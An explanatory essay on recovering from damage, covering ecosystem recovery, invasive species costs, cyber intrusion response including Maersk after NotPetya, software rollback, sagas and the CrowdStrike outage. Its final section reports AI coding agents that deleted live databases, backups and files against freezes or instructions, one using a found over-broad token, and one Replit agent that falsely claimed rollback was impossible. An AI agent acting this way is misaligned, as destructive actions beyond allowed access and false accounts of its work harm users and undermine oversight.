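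Suppose that logging reduces the number of birds in a forest from 100 to 20, and that the number then rises steadily back to 100 over 40 years. The debt is 1,600 bird-years, as much as if the forest had been empty of birds for 16 years. In the model of expected loss, this belongs to the temporary loss, which people suffer even when recovery is certain. (The $T$ in that model was the temporary loss itself, and here it is a length of time.)

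The 2017 analysis used 3,035 sampling plots from 348 studies of forests, grasslands, wetlands, rivers, lakes and seas. It found these average shortfalls:

| Measure | Average yearly shortfall | Average time since recovery began |
|---|---|---|
| Number or mass of organisms | 46–51% | 22 years |
| Diversity of species | 27–33% | 16 years |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% | 24 years |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% | 14 years |

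These figures probably overstate the debt somewhat, because Moreno-Mateos and colleagues counted any excess over the reference level as damage. In more than a third of the comparisons, the recovering site started above that level. Counting the excess as damage makes sense for nitrogen in a polluted lake, but less so for a field that temporarily has more birds than its neighbour.

### The case for optimism

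Jones and Schmitz (2009), in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, drew on 240 studies to reach the much more hopeful conclusion that most ecosystems can recover from very large disturbances within decades, if people want them to. Ecosystems that recovered typically did so in 10 to 20 years. The longest averages were 42 years for forests and 56 years for places that had suffered several kinds of damage at once. Only 5% of the studies reported conclusively that an ecosystem had shifted irreversibly to another state.

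The same paper reports that everything the researchers measured had recovered in 83 of the studies, some of it in 90, and none of it in 67. The recovery times are averages for only the measures that did recover, so they may understate how long recovery takes. However, 54% of the studies with unrecovered measures had probably not run long enough to show whether those measures would recover.

So the optimistic and pessimistic results conflict less than they seem to. A wetland's frogs can return in five years while its carbon stays below normal for a century. Jones and Schmitz were right that damage is rarely beyond all repair, but ecosystems recover partially much more often than completely.

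A larger analysis later led by Holly Jones, the lead author of that paper, supports this reading. *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones et al., 2018) covered 400 studies and 5,142 measured variables. Recovery was under way in every category of ecosystem and damage, at a median rate of 2.9% a year, but ecosystems rarely recovered completely. Recovery also slowed over time, which suggests that the last part is the hardest. This analysis and the one on recovery debt share several authors and started from the same literature search, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

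Jones and colleagues also compared sites where people had only ended the disturbance with sites where they had done further work, such as replanting. On average, the further work made recovery no faster and no more complete. If that is right, removing the cause provides most of the benefit, and spending money on repairs afterwards may add little.

Another possible explanation is that managers do extra work mainly at the sites that are failing to recover by themselves. If the work brought those sites up to the level of the others, the averages would show no benefit even though the work had succeeded. Only 16 of the 400 studies compared the two approaches directly. They also showed no benefit from the extra work, but that is a small number for such a broad conclusion. Jones and colleagues recommend letting an ecosystem recover by itself first, and then tailoring any further work to whatever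 is holding it back.

### Recovered compared with what

All these percentages depend on what researchers take as the undamaged state. A marsh might have had 100 plant species originally, 20 after it was drained, and 60 after restoration. A similar marsh nearby that nobody drained might have 75, because the whole region has lost species. The restored marsh would have three times as many species as it had when it was degraded, 80% as many as its neighbour, and 60% as many as it had originally. All three figures are accurate, and a project's sponsor can choose which one to report.

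Researchers choose different baselines for judging recovery. Meli, Rey Benayas and colleagues (2014), in *Restoration Enhances Wetland Biodiversity and Ecosystem Service Supply, but Results Are Context-Dependent*, compared restored wetlands with both degraded and natural ones, to test both whether restoration helps and whether it is complete. In the 2018 analysis, 79% of the variables were compared with a present-day site. If human activity has already depleted such sites, recovery will look more complete than it is. Of the studies in Jones and Schmitz's 2009 paper, 20% used data from before the disturbance and 58% used an undisturbed site, so at least a fifth had neither. Jones and Schmitz accepted the original researchers' judgement of whether an ecosystem had recovered.

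Data from before the damage do not always provide a better recovery target. *Resilience to Hurricanes Is High in Mangrove Blue Carbon Forests* (2025) used the average of the year before each hurricane, which was reasonable because carbon exchange in undisturbed mangroves varied little. A single earlier year could be a misleading target for a lake that changes a lot from year to year.

These analyses also mostly cover places where somebody ended the damage and then measured what happened. They leave out places like a marsh under a car park or a river that a factory is still polluting. The results therefore show how well ecosystems recover once people stop harming them, but they do not measure how often people stop, and a plan that relies on recovery depends on both.

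### When the cause reproduces

A pollutant does not breed. Once a factory stops discharging a chemical into a river, the amount in the water can only fall. An invasive species, by contrast, goes on multiplying after people have closed the route by which it arrived. If $C$ is the concentration of a pollutant and $N$ is the size of an invading population, the simplest equations for what happens after the source is closed are

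$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -kC \qquad\qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = gN\left(1 - \frac{N}{M}\right)$$

where $k$ is the rate at which the pollutant breaks down or washes away, $g$ is the population's growth rate when it is small, and $M$ is the largest population that the place can support.

The difference in sign changes what a good repair is. Removing 95% of a pollutant solves roughly 95% of the problem. Killing 95% of a population that doubles every year buys about four years, by which time the survivors' descendants number 80% of the original population. Delay is also more expensive. A population that doubles every year, with plenty of room to grow, is about 2,000 times larger after 11 years. (An intruder who goes unnoticed in a computer network can spread in a similar way.)

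An introduced species may do little noticeable damage at first. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* modelled five introduced mammals in Japan. For three of them, including the small Indian mongoose, costs stayed minimal until the population passed a certain density, then rose steeply. People who wait for costs to appear before acting will therefore have a large population to deal with.

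*An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (Leung, Lodge and colleagues, 2002) calculates how much prevention is worth in one such case, the zebra mussel, which spreads between North American lakes on boats and clogs the water pipes of power plants. Once the mussel is established, nobody can control it across a whole lake. A power plant can only poison the mussels in its own pipes, at $1.6 million per treatment, and repeat the treatment when they grow back.

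Leung and colleagues used records from 95 lakes in Michigan to estimate that an uninvaded lake has a 0.7% chance of invasion each month. They calculated that, for a lake with one power plant, it would be worth paying up to $324,000 a year to reduce this chance by a tenth, which implies that each invasion costs about $39 million. In 2001, the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave the states $825,000 to deal with all aquatic invaders in all lakes.

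The $324,000 is the most such a reduction would be worth. Leung and colleagues had no data on what it would cost, but they thought a staffed inspection station would cost less than that. Most lakes have no power plant to protect, although the estimate leaves out harm to native mussels and other wildlife. In a separate hypothetical example, the best 25-year plan included prevention but did not eliminate the risk, because removing the last of it cost more than it saved. The best five-year plan included no spending on prevention, which may help explain why politicians who face elections every few years neglect it.

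In *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022) added up the reliably documented costs of invasive species from 1960 to 2020. Governments and others spent $72.7 billion on managing these species after they arrived and only $2.8 billion on keeping them out. The damage came to $1,130.6 billion.

These totals do not prove that more prevention would have been a better use of the money. Cuthbert and colleagues acknowledge that low prevention spending could partly mean that border checks are cheap and work well. They think this is not the whole explanation, because damage has grown faster than spending on management, and the first recorded spending on a species came an average of 11 years after the first recorded damage. They estimate that this delay cost the world an extra $1.2 trillion. That figure is rough, because their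 model fits one curve to global costs and assumes that management was equally effective throughout. The records are also sparse. Only 24 countries reported any spending specifically on prevention, and according to *Unveiling the hidden economic toll of biological invasions in the European Union*, fewer than 1% of alien species in the EU have documented costs.

*Invasive Insect Species*, a review of the field, reports that economic analyses generally favour preventing or containing an invasion over repairing the damage later. The size of that advantage is less certain than its direction. Since containment is also favoured over repair, acting while the population is small may matter most, even if the species has already arrived.

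### Where ecosystems recovered

The ecosystems that recovered best were mostly those where the damage had ended. Hurricanes are over in days, and the places they hit had the smallest recovery debts in diversity, carbon and nitrogen. Lakes and rivers were the furthest from complete recovery in the 2018 analysis, although most of their organisms are short-lived and should return quickly. Jones and colleagues suggest that fertiliser and other pollution may still be reaching many of these lakes and rivers.

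Wetlands also recovered sooner if species could return from elsewhere. Those that rivers or tides connect to other waters recovered within about 20 to 30 years, while isolated ones that depend on rain or groundwater had not recovered after 50. Wetlands larger than 100 hectares recovered sooner than small ones, and those in warm climates sooner than those in cold ones. These effects are hard to separate because peatlands, for example, tend to be both large and cold. Recovery also depended on what remained in the ground. Where people had removed only the top layer of peat, plants and animals recovered at once, but the soil chemistry had not recovered after 30 years.

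To restore a lake that did have a threshold, people had to reduce nutrients far below the level at which it had tipped, and sometimes remove fish as well.

With invasive species, success depended on finding them early and removing all of them. Inspectors in New Zealand found a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport, and the country eradicated it for about 1.4 million New Zealand dollars. If the ants had spread, the expected damage was at least 318 million a year. This was a recovery, because the ants had already got past the border and built a nest, though Cuthbert and colleagues present it as a success for proactive management. It was cheap because inspectors were looking for ants at the airport.

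## Security incidents found late and removed incompletely

Intruders can spread through a computer network much as an invasive species spreads through a country, but they can also read the email of the people trying to remove them. Advanced intruders often watch the systems of the company they have broken into, so a 2016 recovery guide from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advised that responders have some other way to communicate. Intruders who watch and adapt are hard to remove, and usually become harder to remove the longer they go unnoticed.

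### How organisations respond to an intrusion

The 2012 US guidance treated incident response as occasional work for a separate team. The 2025 revision by Nelson and colleagues involves the whole organisation and divides the work into six functions. Three of these, governing, identifying risks and protecting systems, prevent some incidents and prepare for the others. The remaining three, detecting, responding and recovering, deal with the incidents that occur.

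Suppose a company's monitoring software flags a login from an unusual country. Analysts first decide whether this is an incident, since the software records many events and an odd one may be harmless. If it is, they rank it against any other incidents by scope, likely impact and urgency, not by order of arrival. They might then contain it by disconnecting a laptop, and remove its cause by deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and fixing the weakness that let the intruder in. Staff then restore the systems in order of importance and monitor them to check that the repair has held.

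Nelson and colleagues describe judging an incident's size as one of the hardest parts of this work. The signs may become more obvious as an attack progresses, but by then the attack may have spread much further.

### Restoring systems too early

A company under attack wants its systems back quickly, but restoring them before the intruder is gone can waste the whole effort. NIST gives the example of a directory, the database that records who may use which systems. If staff restore a clean copy while the intruder still controls an account that manages the directory, the intruder can log in and change it again. Staff may even carry out the restoration using an account the intruder has stolen.

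Starting removal early can also warn the intruder, who may switch methods. If that happens, responders lose the evidence that would have led them to other compromised machines. An intruder may also want to return after being removed, whereas the people who released a faulty software update aren't trying to get it reinstalled.

NIST recommends that responders meet two conditions before starting recovery in earnest. They should have a basic idea of what the intruder wants, or expert confirmation that the aim is not apparent. They should also be highly confident that they know how the intruder keeps access, or that the intruder does not mean to stay. Most targeted attacks in large campaigns use several kinds of well-hidden access. Responders cannot always meet these conditions, because an extortionist's deadline may force them to act on the information they have.

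Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident-response company, recommends a recovery environment cut off from the damaged network. Staff can clean and check systems there before reconnecting them, which reduces the risk that restored machines will be repeatedly reinfected.

### How delay makes complete removal unlikely

Suppose that an intrusion begins with one foothold, such as a hidden program or a stolen account, and that the number of footholds doubles every six hours. After $t$ hours there are $2^{t/6}$ of them, which makes 16 after one day and 4,096 after three. If responders remove each foothold with probability $r$, and each removal succeeds or fails independently of the others, then

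$$P(\text{all removed}) = r^{\,2^{t/6}}$$

If responders have a 99% chance of removing each foothold, their chance of removing all 16 after one day is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. After three days there would be 4,096 footholds, and the chance of removing them all would be $0.99^{4096}$, or about $10^{-18}$. Responders would miss 41 on average, and at the same rate of growth these would become 4,096 again in about 40 hours. To have an 85% chance of removing every foothold after three days, responders would have to miss no more than about one in 25,000.

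Searching again improves the chance of removing everything, provided that containment has stopped the survivors from multiplying between searches. If a second search is also 99% reliable and independent of the first, that chance rises to 66%, and a third such search raises it to 99.6%.

Real removals are correlated, because responders who do not know about one kind of hidden program will probably miss every copy of it. In the extreme case, a cleaning tool has a 99% chance of removing every foothold and a 1% chance of removing none. The chance of complete removal is then 99% after either one day or three, but a failure leaves all 4,096 footholds in place. The average number missed is still 41.

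Real intrusions also don't keep doubling, since a network has only so many machines. Spies may keep few footholds and depend more on hiding them well than on having many. If there are ten footholds and responders have an 80% chance of removing each, the chance of removing them all is about 11%.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. According to Fixed Intel, the median in 2015 was 146 days. But the 2025 median was 122 days for both espionage and cases of North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs inside companies. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, averaged 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their activity logs for 90 days, so they may have deleted the evidence of how such an intruder got in before they discover the intrusion. Without that evidence, they cannot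 be sure which weakness to fix.

Mandiant also recorded how victims found out:

| Who gave the first notice | All intrusions | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The share of victims who noticed the intrusion themselves was up from 43% in 2024. A summary on longform.social gives a median delay of 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. In ransomware cases, victims most often learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom demand. Such a demand shortens the detection delay even if victims are no better at detecting intrusions, and it generally arrives after the damage is done. Some of the long-term fall in the median delay may therefore reflect a change in what criminals do.

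These figures exclude intruders who have not been found yet, so the true delays are probably longer. The sample consists of Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, which may involve more skilled intruders than the average small business faces. Mandiant sells investigations and Google sells monitoring tools, so both stand to profit from concern about hidden intruders.

Other attacks have become much faster. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking in and another doing the serious damage. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant advises companies to treat even minor alerts as urgent, because a more dangerous group may gain access before anyone reads the alert.

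### How long recovery takes and what it costs

In IBM's annual study of data breaches, 602 organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). This is much longer than the 14 days, but the two figures are compatible because IBM's is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, and it includes containment as well as detection. In the 2025 edition it also included restoring services, according to Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025). IBM's sample is also broader, as CyberScoop (2025) reported that human error and IT failures caused almost half of the breaches in that edition.

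The average breach cost $4.99 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones cost $4.32 million. Large and complicated breaches both take longer and cost more, so the $1.33 million difference can't all be attributed to delay.

Ransomware victims report faster recoveries. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations with between 100 and 5,000 employees that had suffered an attack in the previous year. Of these, 55% had fully recovered within a week and 83% within a month. The mean recovery cost was $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, but the median was $375,000, so a minority of very large bills account for much of the mean.

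The survey probably makes recovery look somewhat easier than it is. Every victim in the published breakdown had recovered within six months, and the breakdown has no category for victims still recovering. A company that had closed because of an attack would be unlikely to answer. In IBM's 2025 study, by contrast, nearly two-thirds of the organisations said they were still recovering, according to CyberScoop.

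Getting the data back is only part of the repair. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks that Sophos studied, and only 2% of those victims recovered none of it. But in 16% of all the attacks studied, the attackers both encrypted and stole data, and restoring a backup does not undo the theft.

The companies that publish these numbers also sell security products. IBM credits AI and automation with saving $1.93 million per breach and advertises its own products on the same page, but organisations that buy such tools may also be better run in other ways. Sophos, which sells firewalls, found that attackers encrypted data in 50% of cases where the victim's firewall detected the attack before the ransomware ran, and in 71% of cases where the firewall missed it. An outside firm, Vanson Bourne, conducted the survey but relied on victims' own accounts of what their firewalls did.

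IBM and Mandiant also give different impressions of how much AI has changed attacks. More than a quarter of the organisations in IBM's study had faced an AI-driven attack, while Mandiant concluded that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures. Both could be right, because 45% of the AI-driven attacks in IBM's study were deepfake impersonations, which work by deceiving a person.

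### Maersk after NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. It infected more than 60,000 PCs, according to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*. It resembled ransomware, but CIO Dive describes it as a wiper, meaning its purpose was destruction. The US Central Intelligence Agency later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence.

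*Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) reports a 2025 conference talk in which Adam Banks, Maersk's former security chief, described the recovery. The company's operations centre noticed that some offices were not coming online when they should and that others were suddenly logging off. Banks ruled out national holidays and bad weather, then ordered the shutdown of the whole network, which took six to eight hours. This was far quicker than the typical detection in any of the surveys, but still too slow to save most of the computers in the Copenhagen office, where only eight of 3,492 still worked.

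The attack also disabled systems that responders needed. The internet-based phones stopped working, so Banks had an assistant write down phone numbers on paper. Analysts went to a nearby café to find out whether the attackers had singled out Maersk. Maersk was one of about 7,000 companies hit because they did business with Ukraine.

Microsoft broke the encryption, but staff would have had to unlock each machine separately. Banks decided to rebuild the Windows systems from scratch instead of waiting for antivirus companies to find a way to clean them. He believes this saved eight to ten days.

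Maersk's mainframes and central data storage had not been infected, so the company could still recover data from backups. But the index to those backups was on an infected server. Maersk had also lost its working copies of Active Directory, the Windows database of accounts and permissions, and could not easily rebuild the network without one.

One copy survived by chance, because a 48-hour power cut in Lagos, Nigeria, had taken its server offline before NotPetya could reach it. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected them both. Banks estimates that this saved as much as four weeks. The Cipher Brief places the surviving server in Ghana, and reports that Maersk had about 150 servers of this kind but no backups of them. Having so many copies would have protected Maersk well if a machine had broken down, but it did little against software that could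 spread between them.

About 2,000 of Maersk's technical staff worked on the rebuild, with 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM. Sales and support staff learned to set up PCs. A plan to distribute the new software on USB sticks failed because the shops did not have enough, so Maersk sent the software over its partners' networks to their local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks. Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* describes a team that took the virus apart to learn how to stop it from infecting the rebuilt systems. Another team checked more than 1,200 new servers in ten days.

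Accounts of how long the recovery took vary. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. CIO Dive reported him saying that this would normally take six months and that shipping volume fell by only 20% in the meantime. Deloitte says that rebuilding everything took five weeks, and Banks says that the business was not fully back online for three months. These figures probably describe different stages of the recovery, and the ten-day figure is a poor guide to when normal work resumed.

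Estimates of the cost range from at least $250 million to $700 million. The higher figure, from Banks, covers the attack and the recovery but excludes lost revenue.

Maersk could afford a corporate jet and thousands of extra workers, and it borrowed cloud engineers from companies the attack had missed. An attack that hit most large companies at once would have left far fewer engineers to borrow.

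### Preparing for intrusions that get through

No organisation can expect to keep every intruder out, so the Maersk case is not an argument for spending everything on prevention. Nelson and colleagues call another incident inevitable. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, and some attackers use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second most common method was a phone call that tricked somebody into giving access.

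Organisations that use extra login checks still need a plan for when those checks fail. Among the ransomware victims in the Sophos survey whose attackers had used stolen login details, 97% had enabled such checks somewhere in the organisation. The checks may still be useful, because a survey of victims leaves out the attacks that the checks stopped.

The evidence is strongest for backups. Two-thirds of victims whose data was encrypted used backups to recover it, while 48% paid the ransom and got data back, and some did both. But Mandiant reports that criminals now search for backups and delete them before demanding money. Elastio (2026), citing the previous year's Sophos survey, reports that 38% of the organisations that paid more than the original demand said their backups had failed or malfunctioned. A backup that is always connected to the network, or that nobody has tried to restore,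 may therefore be of little use. Sophos recommends testing backups regularly and keeping copies offline or in a form that nobody can alter.

The evidence for response drills is weaker. NIST recommends drills because they can reveal gaps before a crisis. Baker Donelson, which runs drills for clients, also recommends them. Neither supports its recommendation with a measurement of how much drills save. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that in-house teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than outside providers. This may mean that familiarity with a network helps, or that organisations call in outsiders for the harder cases.

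Maersk's experience is a better argument for drills. If the company had rehearsed losing every Windows machine, it could have discovered that it needed a printed phone list, a separate copy of the backup index and an offline copy of Active Directory. All three would have cost very little compared with $700 million.

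## What software rollback restores and what it leaves

Exact copies helped Maersk recover, and they make software the strongest case for recovery in general. Unlike a lake, a program has no hysteresis, so a developer can reinstall last March's version and it will run as it did then. But reinstalling the old version does not reverse what the newer one did in the meantime, such as charging customers' cards.

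### How rollback works

Databases have the strictest form of undo. Moving $100 between two bank accounts takes a subtraction and an addition, and if the computer failed between them, the money would disappear. A database groups the two changes into a transaction and keeps a log of them. If anything goes wrong before the final step, the commit, the database uses the log to undo any changes already made, normally before other users can see the half-finished transfer. After the commit, other people can act on the new balance, and reversing the transfer takes a second transfer.

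Developers usually keep every past version of a program's code, but they keep copies of data for a limited time because data takes up far more space. According to Railway's *Backups*, the cloud company keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. If a fault corrupts a customer's database for ten days before anyone notices, all the daily copies are corrupt, and the newest clean weekly copy may be up to a week older than the fault. If the fault goes unnoticed for 90 days, no clean copy is left.

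Developers can also limit how many people a bad version reaches. In a staged release, they give the new version to a small group of users first, and extend it to more if nothing goes wrong. If a fault affects each user with probability $f$, the chance that it appears at least once among $n$ users is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A company with 100,000 users might release an update to 1,000 of them first. A fault that affects one user in 100 will almost certainly appear in that group. One that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing, although it would affect only about ten people after a full release. Staged release is therefore good at catching common faults that appear quickly, but it is likely to miss faults that are rare but severe, and any that take a month to appear when the trial lasts a week.

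Monitoring software can automate the reversal. It might compare the share of failed page loads in the trial group with the share among everyone else, and return the group to the old version if the difference passes a set limit. This can cut the detection delay to minutes, but only for symptoms that somebody thought to measure, so a check on failed page loads would not detect a version that displays the wrong prices.

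### The DORA research on failed releases

DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has studied software teams since 2014, has the largest body of evidence on this kind of recovery. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on more than 100 hours of qualitative data and a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Its measures include the share of releases that need immediate intervention, called the change fail rate, and the time a team takes to recover from such a release.

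Recovery time and fail rate turned out to be only loosely related, so a team's quick recoveries are poor evidence that it makes few mistakes. Harvey (2026) recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the researchers originally grouped the two measures together as signs of stability. But the fail rate did not correlate significantly with the other measures even in 2014, and RedMonk (2025) describes it as a consistent outlier. In 2024, DORA moved recovery time into the group that measures speed, alongside how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users. This makes sense because a repair is itself a release and goes through the same steps.

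The 2025 survey found that teams using more AI released software faster, but their releases were less stable. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gain in speed was "not a huge improvement". Because the speed measure now includes recovery time, the combined result does not show whether AI made recovery itself faster.

As releases and failures increase, teams must recover faster to keep disruption to users from growing. Suppose a team makes ten releases a day, 5% of them fail, and each failure takes 30 minutes to fix. Users then face an average of 15 minutes of disruption a day. If AI doubles the number of releases and the failure rate rises to 8%, the average rises to 48 minutes, and the team would have to fix each failure in about nine minutes to bring it back to 15. Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity as its number of code changes grew, according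 to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

The survey's design limits what it can show about recovery. DORA's *Survey Questions* asks people to estimate their team's fail rate and to choose one of six bands for how long it "generally" takes to restore service, from less than an hour to more than six months. A team that usually recovers in 20 minutes but once took three weeks would choose the shortest band. The question also groups rollbacks with patches and other fixes, so the answers cannot show how often rollback worked. It asks only about restoring service, so a team could report that its website was running again within an hour even if it had permanently lost a day of orders.

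Since 2023, DORA has counted only failures caused by software changes, not others such as a power failure at a data centre. This makes the measure more consistent but restricts the evidence to the failures that rollback suits best.

Records from CircleCI, which sells a service for testing code, don't rely on people's estimates. CircleCI's *2026 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found that most teams had more failures and longer recoveries as the volume and complexity of their code grew. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), which draws on more than 22 million automated runs, found that developers were fixing broken code sooner by August. But developers catch most of these failures while combining their work, before it reaches any customer. The records are therefore better evidence that teams can adapt within months than evidence about recovery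 from public failures.

### Where undo stops

Suppose an online shop updates its software on Monday, and the new version miscalculates some prices. The staff notice on Thursday and reinstall the old version. New orders now have the right prices, but several problems remain.

The new version may have saved data in a new format. If it stored street and city in separate fields, and the old version expects a single line, the old version cannot read any address that customers entered after Monday. Developers can avoid this by making the new version save both formats for a few weeks, but this kind of recovery depends on their having set that up before the release.

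The shop has also sent emails and taken payments. Staff can send a correction but cannot make customers forget the first email. They can refund an overcharge, but a customer whose account it overdrew may have paid a bank fee or missed the rent.

The biggest obstacle to restoring a backup is often the work done since it was made. If the shop takes 100 orders an hour, it receives 7,200 between Monday and Thursday. Suppose 2% of them, or 144, have the wrong price. Restoring Monday's copy of the database would remove those 144 errors along with 7,056 correct orders. It would be better to keep the current database and correct the 144, if the staff can identify them. If they had noticed the problem after an hour, they would have had 100 orders to check and two to correct. Monday's copy remains usable, but restoring it erases another 100 orders for every hour that passes.

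### Compensating actions

Computer scientists worked out a method for such cases in the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were dealing with transactions that take a long time. A database may lock the records a transaction uses until it finishes, so one long transaction can hold up many short ones. They proposed splitting the long one into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga, and pairing the steps with compensating transactions that make up for them. If the steps are $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ and $C_i$ compensates for $T_i$, the database guarantees one of two outcomes:

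$$T_1\,T_2 \cdots T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1 \cdots T_j\,C_j \cdots C_1$$

Either every step succeeds, or the database compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

A travel agency's software books a flight, then a hotel, then a hire car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. In a saga like this, each booking is final and visible to others as soon as the agency makes it. A single transaction might instead require the airline to lock the seat until the agency had finished with the hotel and the car.

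Compensation gets the traveller out of an unwanted trip, but it doesn't restore the earlier situation. While the agency held the seat, another traveller may have found the flight full and bought a train ticket, and cancelling the booking does nothing for that traveller. The airline may keep a $50 fee, and its records will contain both the booking and the cancellation. The cancellation may also fail if the hotel's computer is down, so the software has to keep trying.

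If only the flight is non-refundable, the agency can reduce the damage by booking it after the hotel and car are confirmed. This is a preventive measure, and it works only if someone has already identified which step is irreversible.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A rollback can also succeed within an hour or two and still leave most of the repair to do. CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. It loads early at startup to catch malicious software that also loads early.

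CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a file to help its Falcon security software detect new attack techniques. The file crashed Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, and machines that first connected after that were safe. But about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of Windows devices, yet the failure disrupted hospitals and airlines.

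CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that the company's tests and pre-release checks had missed since February. One part of Falcon was written to use 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. The tests and the first files, released in March and April, accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never tried to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value, which made Falcon read past the end of its list and crash Windows. The program that checks files before release had approved the July file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

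Withdrawing the faulty file contained the problem by protecting machines that did not yet have it, but machines that already had it crashed again whenever they restarted. The good version was available from CrowdStrike's servers, but CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) acknowledged that some machines might not stay online long enough to receive it. Someone had to start those machines in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand.

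By the end of 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99% of its earlier level. That number includes machines that never received the file, so the recovery rate among those that crashed may have been lower. But the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so nearly all the crashed machines may have recovered.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the files on attack techniques or let customers delay them, because it wanted to respond to new threats quickly. That concern was reasonable, since attackers can use a new technique while customers wait for the file. But if the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that eventually crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, only about 85,000 would have needed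 repair. The company has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

### AI agents that deleted live data

An AI agent can make many changes to a live system before anyone checks what it is doing. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language requests. During a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

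The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in posts quoted by LatestLY (2025) that the rollback had worked, and The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered databases. An agent that caused the damage is a poor source on whether it can be repaired, and if Lemkin had accepted this one's answer, recoverable data might have stayed lost.

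A better-documented case followed on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a test version of the software, the agent found a password-like token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the real database, which Railway hosted. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the same command removed the backups attached to the volume, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

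Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token allowed access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a command sent directly by a program, like the agent's, took effect at once. Railway eventually restored the data from copies it kept elsewhere in case of a disaster at a data centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the founder of PocketOS announced the recovery on 27 April, and the data was apparently complete.

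Other Railway customers got different answers. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had lost a volume through the same kind of command, and an employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, docrocket-mad (2026) asked Railway for a similar recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, but this time someone had run a deletion command inside the database. The accepted answer on the support forum was that Railway could not reverse it, because the safeguards covered only the loss of a volume and this volume was intact. An undo mechanism for one part of a system may not cover another, and customers may not find out until they need it.

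More cases followed in the autumn. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes during a task that involved renumbering pages. Baude recovered them from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Cross also describes an agent that deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. That was too fast for a person watching to stop it. A television production seems to have fared worse. Tom's Hardware reports in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that the deletion erased months of work and that the show could not air.

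PocketOS and Baude recovered their data because there was a copy that the agent could not delete. It is hard to say how typical these cases are, because small permanent losses and deletions reversed within a minute rarely make the news.

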